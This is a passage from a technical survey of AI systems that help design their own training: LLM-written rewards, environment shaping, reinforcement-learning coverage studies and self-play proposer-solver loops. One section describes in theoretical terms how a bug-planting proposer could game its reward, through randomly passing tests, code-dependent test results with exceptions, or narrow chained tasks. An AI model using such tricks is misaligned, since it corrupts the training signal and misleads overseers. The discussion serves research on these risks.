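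A production GT Sophy agent trains for about ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each search trained 20 policies for a fifth as long, which equals the training of four production agents, and the final policy then trained at full length. The AI wrote the reward code, set the weights and chose which policy to build on. People set the goal, the game, the names and comments of the variables, the training settings (taken from GT Sophy) and the limits on collisions and leaving the track. One person also commented on the driving.

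### More elaborate searches

The successors from 2026 mostly try to get more out of each training run. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges all earlier rewards in a tree. At each step, the search either refines a successful reward or returns to a branch it has explored less. The language model can then revise the reward in several ways, such as changing the weights, borrowing parts from other successful rewards, or writing something deliberately different.

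They tested 17 tasks, with 80 training runs per task in one collection and 512 in the other, harder one. For the first collection they report a normalised score,

$$\frac{\text{method}-\text{sparse}}{\text{human}-\text{sparse}},$$

where "sparse" is the result of training directly on the task score and "human" the result with the expert reward. Human performance is therefore 1. With GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini the figures were 1.70 and 0.63. One task shows how much a good reward can add: a robot hand scored 0.03 when it trained on the task score itself, 11.41 with the expert reward and 24.04 with RF-Agent's.

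*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reward parts instead of whole programs. The language model adds, deletes or rewrites parts, and each reward is a weighted sum of up to five of them. The weights depend partly on the model's judgement and partly on how closely a part's value rose and fell with performance in earlier runs. If every new version does clearly worse than the best so far, the search goes back to the previous pool. MLREF used 81 training runs per task, while Eureka and RF-Agent used 80 each. All three used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model.

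Liu and colleagues report an average 25.2% above the best competitor on seven tasks that they class as locomotion, and 6.6% above it on ten manipulation tasks. MLREF came first on only four of the seven and two of the ten, though, and the larger figure depends on a single task. When a robot arm has to open a cabinet, the expert reward scores 0.11 and the sparse one 0.04. Dividing by such a small difference turns MLREF's 0.997 into a normalised score of nearly 14. The published task scores allow a recalculation without the cabinet:

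| Method | Average over seven tasks | Average without the cabinet task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

On the other six tasks, the original method from 2023 comes out slightly ahead. The same correction reduces RF-Agent's lead in its own tests with GPT-4o to 1.34 against 1.19, but with GPT-4o-mini it keeps a clearer lead of 1.25 against 0.83. I think a clever search mainly makes up for a weak language model. MLREF's own tests on three tasks are consistent with this. It kept 41% of its performance when the older GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 73% when the pool was removed.

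Gao and colleagues acknowledge that none of this reduced the number of training runs. In both projects, the AI wrote the reward and decided how to revise it, while people fixed the search procedure, task scores, simulators and training settings.

### Behaviour that is easier to see than to measure

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) returns to goals that have no score. A user asks for a way of moving, such as a trot for a four-legged robot. A policy can earn a high reward for forward speed by pulling the robot along with its front legs and dragging the hind ones, which is not a trot. ROOT therefore has Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model that handles video, watch each trained policy and describe what is wrong. In three separate roles, Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposes the next change, criticises the proposal and settles on an experiment. ROOT keeps every attempt, including the failures,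 in a tree.

Over seven tasks, three other video models gave ROOT's policies an average score of 4.14 out of 5 for matching the request, against 3.56 for the best competing method. People comparing videos of three unusual gaits preferred ROOT in 51–63% of the comparisons in which they had a preference, though 51% is nearly an even split. The trot also worked on a real robot, where it was more regular than that of the manufacturer's controller over seven or eight trials.

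Memory and video both seem to matter. On three gaits, accuracy measured from the robot's foot contacts averaged 51%. It fell to 11% when the model could no longer see earlier experiments, and to 2% when it also lost the video descriptions. But a video judge can be badly wrong. The panel gave a competitor's trot 3.94 out of 5, although its measured accuracy was zero. The mistake could be detected from foot-sensor data because people had written a formula defining a trot.

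ROOT trains every candidate from scratch, for at least 20 million simulated steps on most tasks. Sadikoglu and colleagues count failed attempts towards the budget, but they report what they used in processor hours and model requests and don't give the number of runs. The AI chose the reward programs, the changes and the final policy. People set the gait descriptions, the simulators, the training settings and the measurements in the final test. They also required every reward for trotting and pacing to include certain parts, including one for the timing of foot contacts, which largely defines a trot.

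### The reward is one setting among several

All these systems work on rewards inside environments that engineers had already prepared. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, argue that this preparation is the real bottleneck. Engineers also choose what the policy observes, what its actions mean, where each attempt starts, which goals it practises and when a hopeless attempt ends. In formal terms, they look for a transformation $f$ of the original environment $E$ that solves

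$$\max_f\; J(\pi_f;\,E_{\text{test}}), \qquad \pi_f = \arg\max_\pi J(\pi;\, f(E)).$$

The inner problem is to train a policy $\pi_f$ in the modified environment. In the outer problem, the modification's score is that policy's performance $J$ in unmodified test environments, so a modification that makes training easy but teaches the wrong thing scores badly.

To show how much these choices matter, they took three standard robot tasks and removed one human choice at a time. The scores are not comparable between columns:

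| Human choice removed | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Prepared actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Prepared observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| Early end to failed attempts | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starting states | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |

The humanoid lost about 31% of its score without the shaped reward and nearly all of it without prepared observations or actions. The tasks come from the same collection as Eureka's first nine, so people had already chosen the observations and actions before GPT-4 wrote its first reward.

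Park and colleagues then had Eureka design the reward, observations and actions for the four-legged robot, separately and in combination. The human design scored 0.973. Eureka scored 0.986 when it designed only the reward, 0.967 with only the observations and 0.982 with only the actions. It scored 0.196 when it designed the reward and observations together, and 0.536 with the reward and actions. When it had to design all three, GPT-4 produced no working code. In each case, people fixed the remaining parts of the environment, the task score, the simulator and the training method.

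The choices depend on one another, which may explain the collapse. A reward for matching a commanded speed is of little use if the new observations leave out the speed. Park and colleagues found that improving one component at a time could get stuck, even when the human design was available as a candidate. Further improvement then required changing two to four components together.

The later Gran Turismo system, RF-Agent, MLREF and ROOT search only over rewards and leave observations, actions and termination as people set them. The negative result was obtained in 2024 with GPT-4 on one robot. The language model had a large effect in MLREF's tests, which is a reason to expect a better result today, but an experiment would be needed to confirm it.

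The point also applies to office work. For a spreadsheet policy, the observations are the cells it can see, the actions are its tools, and an attempt ends at the step limit. Most of the gain in SheetAlign came from the interface, so an AI that could improve only the reward would have been limited to the smaller part of that gain.

### From simulated control to office work

People chose the simulator in all of these experiments and the success measure in most of them. For office and software work, the simulator is probably a smaller obstacle than the success measure. A simulated robot only approximates a real one, so engineers varied friction and weight during the trotting robot's training to cover the difference. But a policy learning office work can practise in the spreadsheet program people use, and one learning software work can run actual code. The customers and colleagues who react to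 the work are harder to simulate.

The robot policies were also not pretrained, which is why training on the task score alone often failed. Gains as large as those in robotics seem unlikely for a language model that already completes some spreadsheet tasks.

A more practical problem is that the best of many training runs tends to look better than it is. Suppose a company lets an AI write 80 versions of SheetAlign's partial-credit formula, trains a policy on each, and keeps the one that gets the most workbooks entirely right. At a true accuracy of 30% on 912 test problems, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. If all 80 versions were equally good and their errors independent, the best would still appear about 3.7 points better than it was. The gap would be smaller if the policies failed on the same problems, but it could easily exceed the 1.2 points that training added in SheetAlign.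 The company would need to test the winner on fresh problems to find out how good it was. Liu and colleagues saw something similar with reduced versions of MLREF, which often picked rewards that did well during the search and worse in the final test.

The success measure is the hardest part to hand over to the AI. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) let language models derive it from a written description of the system and the goal. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better, but the average candidate failed, so they needed several searches to find a good one. The AI decided the rewards, the measures and the ranking, while people set the description, the goal and the training environment.

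This approach worked for control tasks, where a description of the goal largely determines what to measure. Software work has tests that can serve as a task score, although they contain errors of their own. A revenue report is more like the race in Gran Turismo. A program can count correct totals as easily as overtakes, but whether the report is useful to the sales director is a matter of judgement, as sportsmanship was in the race. Removing one person's comments reduced the number of acceptable results for sportsmanship from ten out of ten to three.

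## Experiments on narrowing the search

A reward function can score only the actions a policy takes. In the spreadsheet projects, engineers limited the actions available to the policy by choosing its tools. Developers of game-playing programs gave similar help, which some of them removed over several years.

### Removing human help in games

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It had first learned to imitate moves from about 30 million positions in human games. An empty Go board offers 361 moves, and the imitation network steered AlphaGo's look-ahead search towards the few that a strong player might consider. The network was in effect a pretrained prior that made the search less likely to examine other moves but did not forbid them. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move because the search found that it led to good positions, although the network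 put the chance of a human choosing it at only about one in 10,000.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games, starting from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. For comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. MuZero (2019) then looked ahead without being given the rules. It learned to predict the consequences of moves and still matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. The game program still enforced the rules by listing the legal moves in the current position and reporting the winner.

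Removing this help was possible because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly and with very little compute, so it can play millions of games and score each one without error. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right. Two copies of the same player each win about half their games, even if both play at random, so there are always wins and losses to learn from. Writing a revenue report, by contrast, doesn't involve an opponent that improves at the same pace as the writer.

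OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team battle game Dota 2 in 2019, also learned through self-play with an exact simulator. But a Dota match involves about 20,000 decisions per player, compared with about 150 in a game of Go, so the final result is weak evidence of whether any one decision was good. OpenAI kept shaped rewards for intermediate gains such as gold and kills, and limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes.

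The DeepMind programs chose their moves and, from AlphaGo Zero onwards, learned strategy without human examples. People fixed the game, the scoring and the look-ahead procedure. OpenAI Five chose how its heroes moved and fought, while people fixed the intermediate rewards and the hero pool, and scripted routine tasks such as buying items.

### The pretrained prior as a limit on the search

A language model has far more options at each step than a Go player. If it picks from 100,000 word fragments each time, there are $10^{100}$ possible answers of just 20 fragments. Random search would find nothing useful, but pretraining makes the model put most of its probability on sensible attempts, so nobody has to list the permitted ones. Reinforcement learning then adjusts what the model already tends to try.

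Suppose one way of completing the revenue table has a one in ten chance of appearing in a rollout, and another has a one in a billion chance. A group of eight rollouts has a 57% chance of containing the common solution. Even if training returns to the task 1,000 times, for a total of 8,000 rollouts, the rare solution has only about a one in 125,000 chance of appearing at all. It would take about 693 million rollouts to give it a 50% chance. Even if the rare solution is much better, its reward can't affect training unless it appears in a rollout.

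Unlimited sampling would not remove the prior's influence either. Many training recipes subtract a penalty when the policy drifts away from its starting point, an objective that Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, write out. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the best policy under this objective multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = e^{\beta}\,\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

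Here $s$ and $s'$ are the solve rates before and after training, and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. With a factor of 1,000, a solve rate of one in ten rises to 99%, but one in a billion rises only to one in a million.

A prior that leans slightly the wrong way on each choice can make solutions this rare, and can therefore be much worse than no prior. In the earlier problem with 20 two-way choices, a policy that gets each choice right 89% of the time succeeds in about one attempt in ten. A policy that gets each choice right only 35.5% of the time succeeds about once in a billion attempts, roughly a thousand times less often than tossing a coin for each choice would.

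### More reliable, or able to do more?

If reinforcement learning mostly amplifies existing habits, a model that hasn't had it should, with enough attempts, solve whatever the trained model solves. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) before and after reinforcement learning. They also tested models on programming and on questions about images.

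The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models (the models before this training) overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model's coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but coverage at 256 attempts fell. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight helped a little, but the base model still came out ahead.

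Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 128 attempts 12% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the AIME problems it rarely solved. In five of the six clear cases, they found at least one correct line of reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess would have to pass a whole set of tests.

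People chose the problems, the graders and the training settings, and the AI decided only how to solve the problems. These experiments therefore measure ordinary training and don't test whether an AI could set it up better.

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and others at NVIDIA, argued that longer and more varied training does extend the range of problems a model can solve. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given.

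Wu and colleagues, four of whom co-wrote ProRL, later tested ProRL's models on about 3,400 questions with far more attempts per question, from 1,024 to 16,384 depending on the test. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On some puzzles, the first version still solved more than the starting model at the largest number of attempts shown, so part of the original claim holds.

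These losses came with large gains in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised the share of questions that the model solved in one attempt from 12% to 96%, though with 2,048 attempts it solved 100% both before and after training. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of questions in one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the base model solved 40%.

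Some of the evidence for lost coverage is weak. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and ProRL's first version solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. With that many attempts, random guessing would almost always hit each right answer at least once, and Wu and colleagues did not check the reasoning. Training also made ProRL's answers less varied, so it was less likely to hit a right answer by luck. One larger model, with 14 billion parameters, had 16 gains and 23 losses, a difference that could easily be chance. The imbalance of 175 to 48 is much harder to dismiss.

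In ProRL, the AI decided how to solve each task. People chose the mix of tasks, the graders and the length of the run, and they periodically reset the reference model used for the drift penalty.

### Attempts to get outside the range

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tracks changes in the models' weights and reports a compatible result. Training mostly strengthened solution paths that had become dominant early, and the paper concludes that future methods must promote paths that are rare at the start.

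Working with tools might make this easier, because each result changes what the model can do next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. They tested it on 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Each model had 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The trained model solved five questions that the base model never solved, and failed one that the base model had solved.

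Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what the model can do on tasks that build on earlier results. But the model gained five questions and lost one both on those tasks and on questions that needed two unrelated searches. The total of ten gains and two losses would be fairly unlikely by chance, with a probability of about 4%. However, the base model has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts at a question it solves 1% of the time, so some of the gains may be old solutions that became more common. This explanation also fits the mechanism that Zhai and colleagues describe, in which training favoured strategies the model already had and mainly improved its use of the search results.

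The AI decided what to search for and how to answer. People fixed the 200 training questions, the search tool, the ten paragraphs available for each question and the exact-match grader.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added solutions from a teacher model to reinforcement learning. They gave each of five models 256 attempts per problem to find the problems it rarely or never solved. The teacher then wrote solutions for 20 of these problems, and the model in training imitated them before continuing with reinforcement learning. They ran this procedure three times. Coverage at 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over three mathematics tests, while reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points.

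The second average combines very different results. In the published scores, training without the teacher raised Qwen3-8B's coverage by about 14 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by about 15. So ordinary reinforcement learning can sometimes widen a model's range considerably, or at least appear to.

The appearance may be misleading, because the test conditions seem to have held some models back. The starting version of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt, although its developer had reported 86%. A tight limit on answer length is a likely reason. If so, the model may have produced some of the apparently new solutions by learning to write more briefly. The counts of unsolved problems also don't always match the percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems, but the reported count is 86.

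The comparison with the teacher still suggests that a few well-chosen examples can make problems usable for training. In this experiment, AI wrote the example solutions, and the trained model's failures determined which problems were candidates. People chose the problem collection, the difficulty bands, the number of examples, the instructions to the teacher and the rule for choosing the next training range.

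Imitation does not always widen the range. Wu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six of their mathematics tests, whereas reinforcement learning on the same problems reduced it on four. But in Zhai and colleagues' experiment, imitation reduced the number of solvable two-step questions from 77 to 73. The researchers had assembled their examples from annotations that marked the right paragraphs, so the quality and form of the examples may matter more than whether imitation is used.

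### A search over all programs

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with two small, randomly initialised models instead of a pretrained one. One model, the generator, wrote short programs in a language that can in principle express any computation. The other, the learner, practised predicting the next byte of the programs' output. Unlike proposers that invent coding tasks for a pretrained model, the generator started with no knowledge of code or language.

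The generator learned through reinforcement learning, with a high reward when a program's output would move the learner's weights in the direction they had moved over the second half of the run so far. This reward favours patterns that the learner has begun to pick up but has not mastered. Cowsik and colleagues rejected a reward for output that was merely hard to predict, since random bytes are hard to predict and teach the learner nothing.

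The learner became better at predicting text, images, speech, music and DNA without training on any of them. Its loss, which measures prediction error, followed the curve

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation, $A$ and $\alpha$ describe the improvement, and $E$ is the level at which it would stop. The exponents were broadly similar to those from ordinary pretraining, but a similar rate of improvement can still end at a much worse level.

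The experiments were small, with models under 25 million parameters, contexts of at most 4,096 bytes, and runs of up to 34 billion tokens. In a test with million-parameter learners, the loss on web text was 5.34 bits per byte, compared with 7.75 for learners trained on randomly drawn programs and 8 for blind guessing. Predicting from English character frequencies alone would give a loss below 5, so these learners were far from useful language models.

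Transfer from self-play was still measurable when models were then trained on natural data. A model with 24.4 million parameters needed 320 million tokens of natural audio data to converge when it started from the self-play weights, compared with 496 million when it started from random weights. By the end of training, most of the difference in quality had disappeared. The comparison leaves out the computation spent on self-play.

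The generator concentrated on structured programs. By round 512 it had found programs for Fibonacci-like sequences, while a search of 164 million random programs found none. But the precise reward may have mattered less than this suggests. Cowsik and colleagues also shuffled the rewards among the programs in each round, so that a program's reward no longer depended on its own output. Judging by their published losses, about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs remained for text and a little over a third for images. The remaining improvement must come from other parts of the procedure, or simply from the generator drifting away from uniform randomness.

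Human knowledge of structure also remained useful when it matched the data. Learners trained on artificial grammars, which people had designed to resemble the nested structure of language, did better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

The AI decided which programs supplied the training data, but people chose the programming language and added ten shortcut instructions to its eight basic ones. They chose the reward after comparing several candidates, and tuned the training settings by checking predictions on real text and DNA.

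### Replacing limits and excluding solutions

These experiments support the claim that a prior can replace many hand-made limits. A language model doesn't need a list of permitted sentences as OpenAI Five needed a restricted hero pool, and Cowsik and colleagues' generator learned to avoid most useless programs without anyone specifying which they were. The resulting reliability may be most of what matters to a company that wants revenue reports. An employee will read one or two reports, and has little use for one correct report among a thousand unless a grader can find it.

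The prior may still put the right solutions out of reach. Suppose the sales records list returned goods as positive amounts and mark them with a code in another column. A policy that strongly tends to add up all the amounts may fail in every rollout, and more training on the same task will not help. An engineer can find and change a hand-made limit in the code, but a tendency in the model's weights shows up only as repeated failure, which looks the same as failure on an impossible task.

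This matters more when AI also designs the training. If the same model proposes the subgoals or selects the tasks, it may overlook the return codes for the same reason the policy does. A different prompt, a check against last year's totals, or another model could reveal them. Repeated rounds add another risk because each starts from the policy the previous one produced. Training can make a solution rarer with little effect on today's reports, but a harder task may need that solution later.

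## Experiments in which a model sets its own tasks

A policy that fails every rollout on the sales records with return codes might still learn from an easier workbook, such as one with only three returns. Several research groups have used a language model, often the one being trained, to create such easier tasks.

### The proposer and solver loop

These systems have two roles. The *proposer* invents tasks and the *solver* attempts them. (Some papers call the proposer a challenger, and the conjecturer that Chen and Li analysed does the same job for theorems.) One round usually goes as follows:

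1. The proposer receives a prompt, sometimes with source material, and writes a task. This could be a workbook of sales records, an instruction and a program that checks the result.
2. A *gate*, which is a filter, discards tasks that don't run, repeat earlier ones or break some other rule.
3. The solver makes several attempts at each remaining task, often eight, and a grader scores them.
4. Each successful attempt earns the solver a reward. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate, and is higher for tasks that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.
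5. The training procedure updates both roles, and the next round starts with a slightly different solver.

If one model both proposes and solves tasks under different prompts, the last step updates it for both roles together, so practice at writing tasks also changes how it solves them. The loop needs a lot of computation. Comparing eight proposed tasks takes 64 rollouts if the solver attempts each task eight times.

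An invented task comes with no answer key, so the system needs another source of correct answers. Two well-known systems from 2025 get them in different ways. In *Absolute Zero*, a single model proposes and solves coding tasks, and a Python interpreter determines the correct answers. For example, if the task is to predict what a short program prints, running the program gives the right answer even if the proposer would have got it wrong.

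*R-Zero* trains two copies of the same starting model and uses the most frequent answer as the answer key. This works for questions that no program can check, but it can turn a common mistake into the key. If five of eight attempts at the revenue table add the returned goods instead of subtracting them, R-Zero would count those five as correct and train the solver away from the three that were right.

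The proposers' rewards differ too. If $s$ is the solve rate, Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward of $1-s$, or zero if every attempt fails, so the hardest solvable tasks get the highest reward. R-Zero gives $1 - 2|s - \tfrac12|$, minus a penalty for repeating questions, so the reward is highest for questions that split the solver's answers evenly, which a vague question can do as well as a hard one.

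In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared Absolute Zero and R-Zero on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. With a model of 4 billion parameters, the average score rose from 41.9 to 46.9 with Absolute Zero and to 48.2 with R-Zero. With 8 billion parameters, it rose from 49.9 to 52.8 with Absolute Zero and to 53.7 with R-Zero. The comparison is a little loose because they ran R-Zero themselves but took Absolute Zero's scores from another paper. Nearly a third of R-Zero's gain with the smaller model came from a single test of grade-school word problems.

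R-Few shows the proposer up to five human-written questions at a time and also trains the solver on such questions. With about 11,600 of them, it scored 50.7 at one model size and 56.7 at the other. A model trained on the full collection of 232,000 questions scored 54.3 and 56.0. The small sample therefore gave most of the benefit of the full collection at the first size and slightly more benefit than the full collection at the second.

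In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the AI decided which questions to ask, and in R-Zero its answers also served as the answer key. In R-Few, the AI wrote the new questions and answered them. In all three, people chose the kind of question, the reward formulas, the tests and how to decide which answers counted as correct. They also supplied R-Few's examples.

### Bugs that a model plants and repairs

This loop is more practical in software, because real projects come with automatic tests that developers wrote to check their code. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta to insert bugs into existing projects and then repair them.

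Each input is a packaged copy of a project's code with everything needed to run it. The system provides no list of known bugs, no instructions for running the tests and no information about the programming language. The proposer explores the project with a command line and an editor, and has to hand in five files:

- a script that runs a selection of the project's tests
- a list of the test files involved
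- a small program that converts the test output into a list of passes and failures
- a patch, or file of changes, that puts the bug into the code
- a second patch that deletes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the bug.

The second patch weakens the tests to imitate real bugs, which survive because no test catches them. The solver gets the buggy code, the weakened tests and, as its instructions, the changes that would restore the tests. It has to make the code pass the restored tests. The system deletes the project's history so that the solver can't look up the original code there. Before grading, it restores the listed test files, so the solver gains nothing by editing them.

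A bug enters training only if it passes automatic checks. The test files must exist in the original project and include every file that the second patch changes. The conversion program must work, and enough tests must pass on the original code. The bug must affect a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of tests fail. Weakening the tests must hide some of those failures.

The last check restores the changed files one at a time. Restoring each file must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that the change to it was part of the bug. This rule also excludes some realistic bugs. If every failing test needs the same two files repaired, restoring either one alone makes no test pass, and the system rejects the bug.

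If the solver's patch doesn't make all the tests pass, the system can apply that patch to the code and give the result to the solver as a new task. These "higher-order" bugs resemble developers' everyday mistakes more than missing blocks of code do. Wei and colleagues stopped after one such step because further steps would be more likely to duplicate existing bugs.

The trained model scored 10.4 percentage points higher than the starting model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 7.8 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 harder ones. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Auditors have since found flaws in both benchmarks, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

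Wei and colleagues also trained the same starting model on the same projects using problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model scored higher than this one throughout training on both benchmarks. The result is more impressive because the benchmarks, like the human-made training tasks, describe problems in ordinary language, while the self-play solver had been given only tests during training. But the comparison used only one collection of human tasks, and training on a better collection might have produced higher scores than self-play.

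The claim that the system needs no human-made tests also needs qualifying, because the tests had to be in the project already, even though nobody pointed the model to them. The model decided which tests to use, how to run them, what to break and how to repair it. People supplied the projects and their tests, the checks and their thresholds, the reward formulas, the tools and the instructions for making bugs.

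### What the proposer earns

The proposer's reward for a bug with solve rate $s$ is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails the checks,}\\ -\alpha & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1-(1+\alpha)s & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.8$. Eight attempts at repair then give the following rewards, next to what the other two systems would pay at the same solve rate:

| Solve rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty for repetition | Self-play SWE-RL |
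|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur | −0.8 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | −0.575 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

(A solve rate of zero can't occur in R-Zero because the most frequent answer always matches itself.)

The proposer seems to do best with bugs that the solver repairs once in eight attempts. But a bug whose true solve rate is 1/8 goes unrepaired in all eight attempts 34% of the time, and then earns −0.8. If $p$ is the true solve rate, the expected reward for a valid bug works out as

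$$R(p) = 1 - (1+\alpha)\big[\,p + (1-p)^8\,\big].$$

This is largest at about $p = 0.26$, where it equals 0.37. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2. At a solve rate of 0.26, about 91% of groups contain both successes and failures, so a proposer that maximizes its own reward also supplies usable tasks. The value of $\alpha$ doesn't affect the best target, only how bad an unsuitable bug is compared with an invalid one.

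This part of the reward made little difference in practice. When Wei and colleagues instead gave the proposer +1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, the trained model did almost as well. The original reward is probably too noisy for the proposer to learn much from it about what makes a bug hard. Between true solve rates of 15% and 40%, the expected reward varies only from 0.24 to 0.37, while one lucky repair can raise the reward for a single bug from −0.8 to 0.775.

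A model trained on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs did worse than one that kept producing new bugs. The comparison changed two things, because the model trained on saved bugs also stopped practising how to plant them. Training only on planting bugs made the model worse at repairing them.

### How a proposer could maximise its reward

In Go, a player can increase its reward only by playing better, but Wei and colleagues identified several ways a proposer could get the highest possible reward while the solver learned nothing.

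The simplest way for the proposer to keep the solve rate at the desired 26% is to write a test that passes at random with that probability, whatever the solver does. Requiring tests to give the same result every time wouldn't help much, because the proposer could make the result depend on the exact text of the submitted code. Different repairs would then pass or fail unpredictably, and the proposer could add an exception for the original code so that the bug passes the checks. If the proposer can't change the tests, it could put the random failure in the program itself and make the surrounding code so obscure that the solver can't find it.

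In a less devious strategy, the proposer could stay with one narrow type of task and adjust its difficulty. It might ask for multiplications of ever longer numbers, or chain several tasks together. Two independent steps, each with a solve rate of 50%, give a combined rate of 25%, which is very close to the best target. As the solver improves, the proposer adds steps, and the solver practices only one kind of problem.

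These strategies are theoretical, and a proposer may never discover them. Wei and colleagues still conclude that long self-play is undesirable here, although it made AlphaZero strong. They recommend basing tasks on a large variety of real projects and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. Both recommendations limit the AI's role in setting tasks.

They also tried having the model describe its bugs in ordinary language, as a user would. The descriptions often copied the tests, made little sense or repeated one another. This is a serious limitation for office work, where a task usually begins with a person's request.

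### Using failures to choose the next tasks

A solve rate shows that a task is hard but not why. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a small policy, Qwen3-4B, a breakdown of its own mistakes and asked it to plan its next round of training. The tasks are program-generated puzzles in which several agents must cross a grid to their goals without colliding or falling into holes. For each of eight grid sizes, the policy sets what share of the 4,000 training puzzles have that size, what share of cells are holes, and how often an agent must wait for another. Its plan is therefore 24 numbers, which it revised after the first and second of three training rounds.

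Training used puzzles with two agents, and the tests had three to five. The table gives the percentage of valid solutions:

| Who configured the later rounds | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (one random configuration) | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| The untrained starting model | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| The policy in training | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
| The policy in training, with a full description of the training method | 38.8 | 24.8 | 14.2 |

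The untrained model first put all the puzzles into the four smallest grid sizes. The model being trained spread them more evenly and favoured the sizes just below the largest. It gave the largest size only 5% of the puzzles, and then 3%. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that training improves a model's ability to diagnose its own weaknesses.

The last row is a reason for caution, because the same policy chose configurations that did worse than the random one when its prompt included details of the training algorithm and reward. Chen and colleagues also picked their final prompt from six versions by comparing results on the test puzzles, so its reported results are probably somewhat too high. A single random configuration is also a weak baseline, since an engineer would be unlikely to choose settings at random.

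They also claim that their small model beat much larger ones, such as GPT-5.4, at designing environments. But the published comparison tests the larger models only on solving the puzzles, not on designing environments. The AI chose the values of the puzzle generator's 24 settings. People wrote the generator, the limits on its settings, the grader and the advice in the prompt, which included mastering easy puzzles before moving on to hard ones.

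A model's explanation of its failures can also be wrong. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) describes a way to check such explanations for agents that learn to navigate. A language model compares successful and failed episodes and proposes a measurable feature that might explain the difference. A program then tests the feature on all the recorded episodes and keeps it only if the success rate differs enough between those with low and high values, by a standard that people set. The remaining features guide the generation of new environments. For spreadsheets, the model might suggest that dates stored as text cause the errors, and the program would compare results on workbooks with and without them.

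### Rewriting a task and checking that it helped

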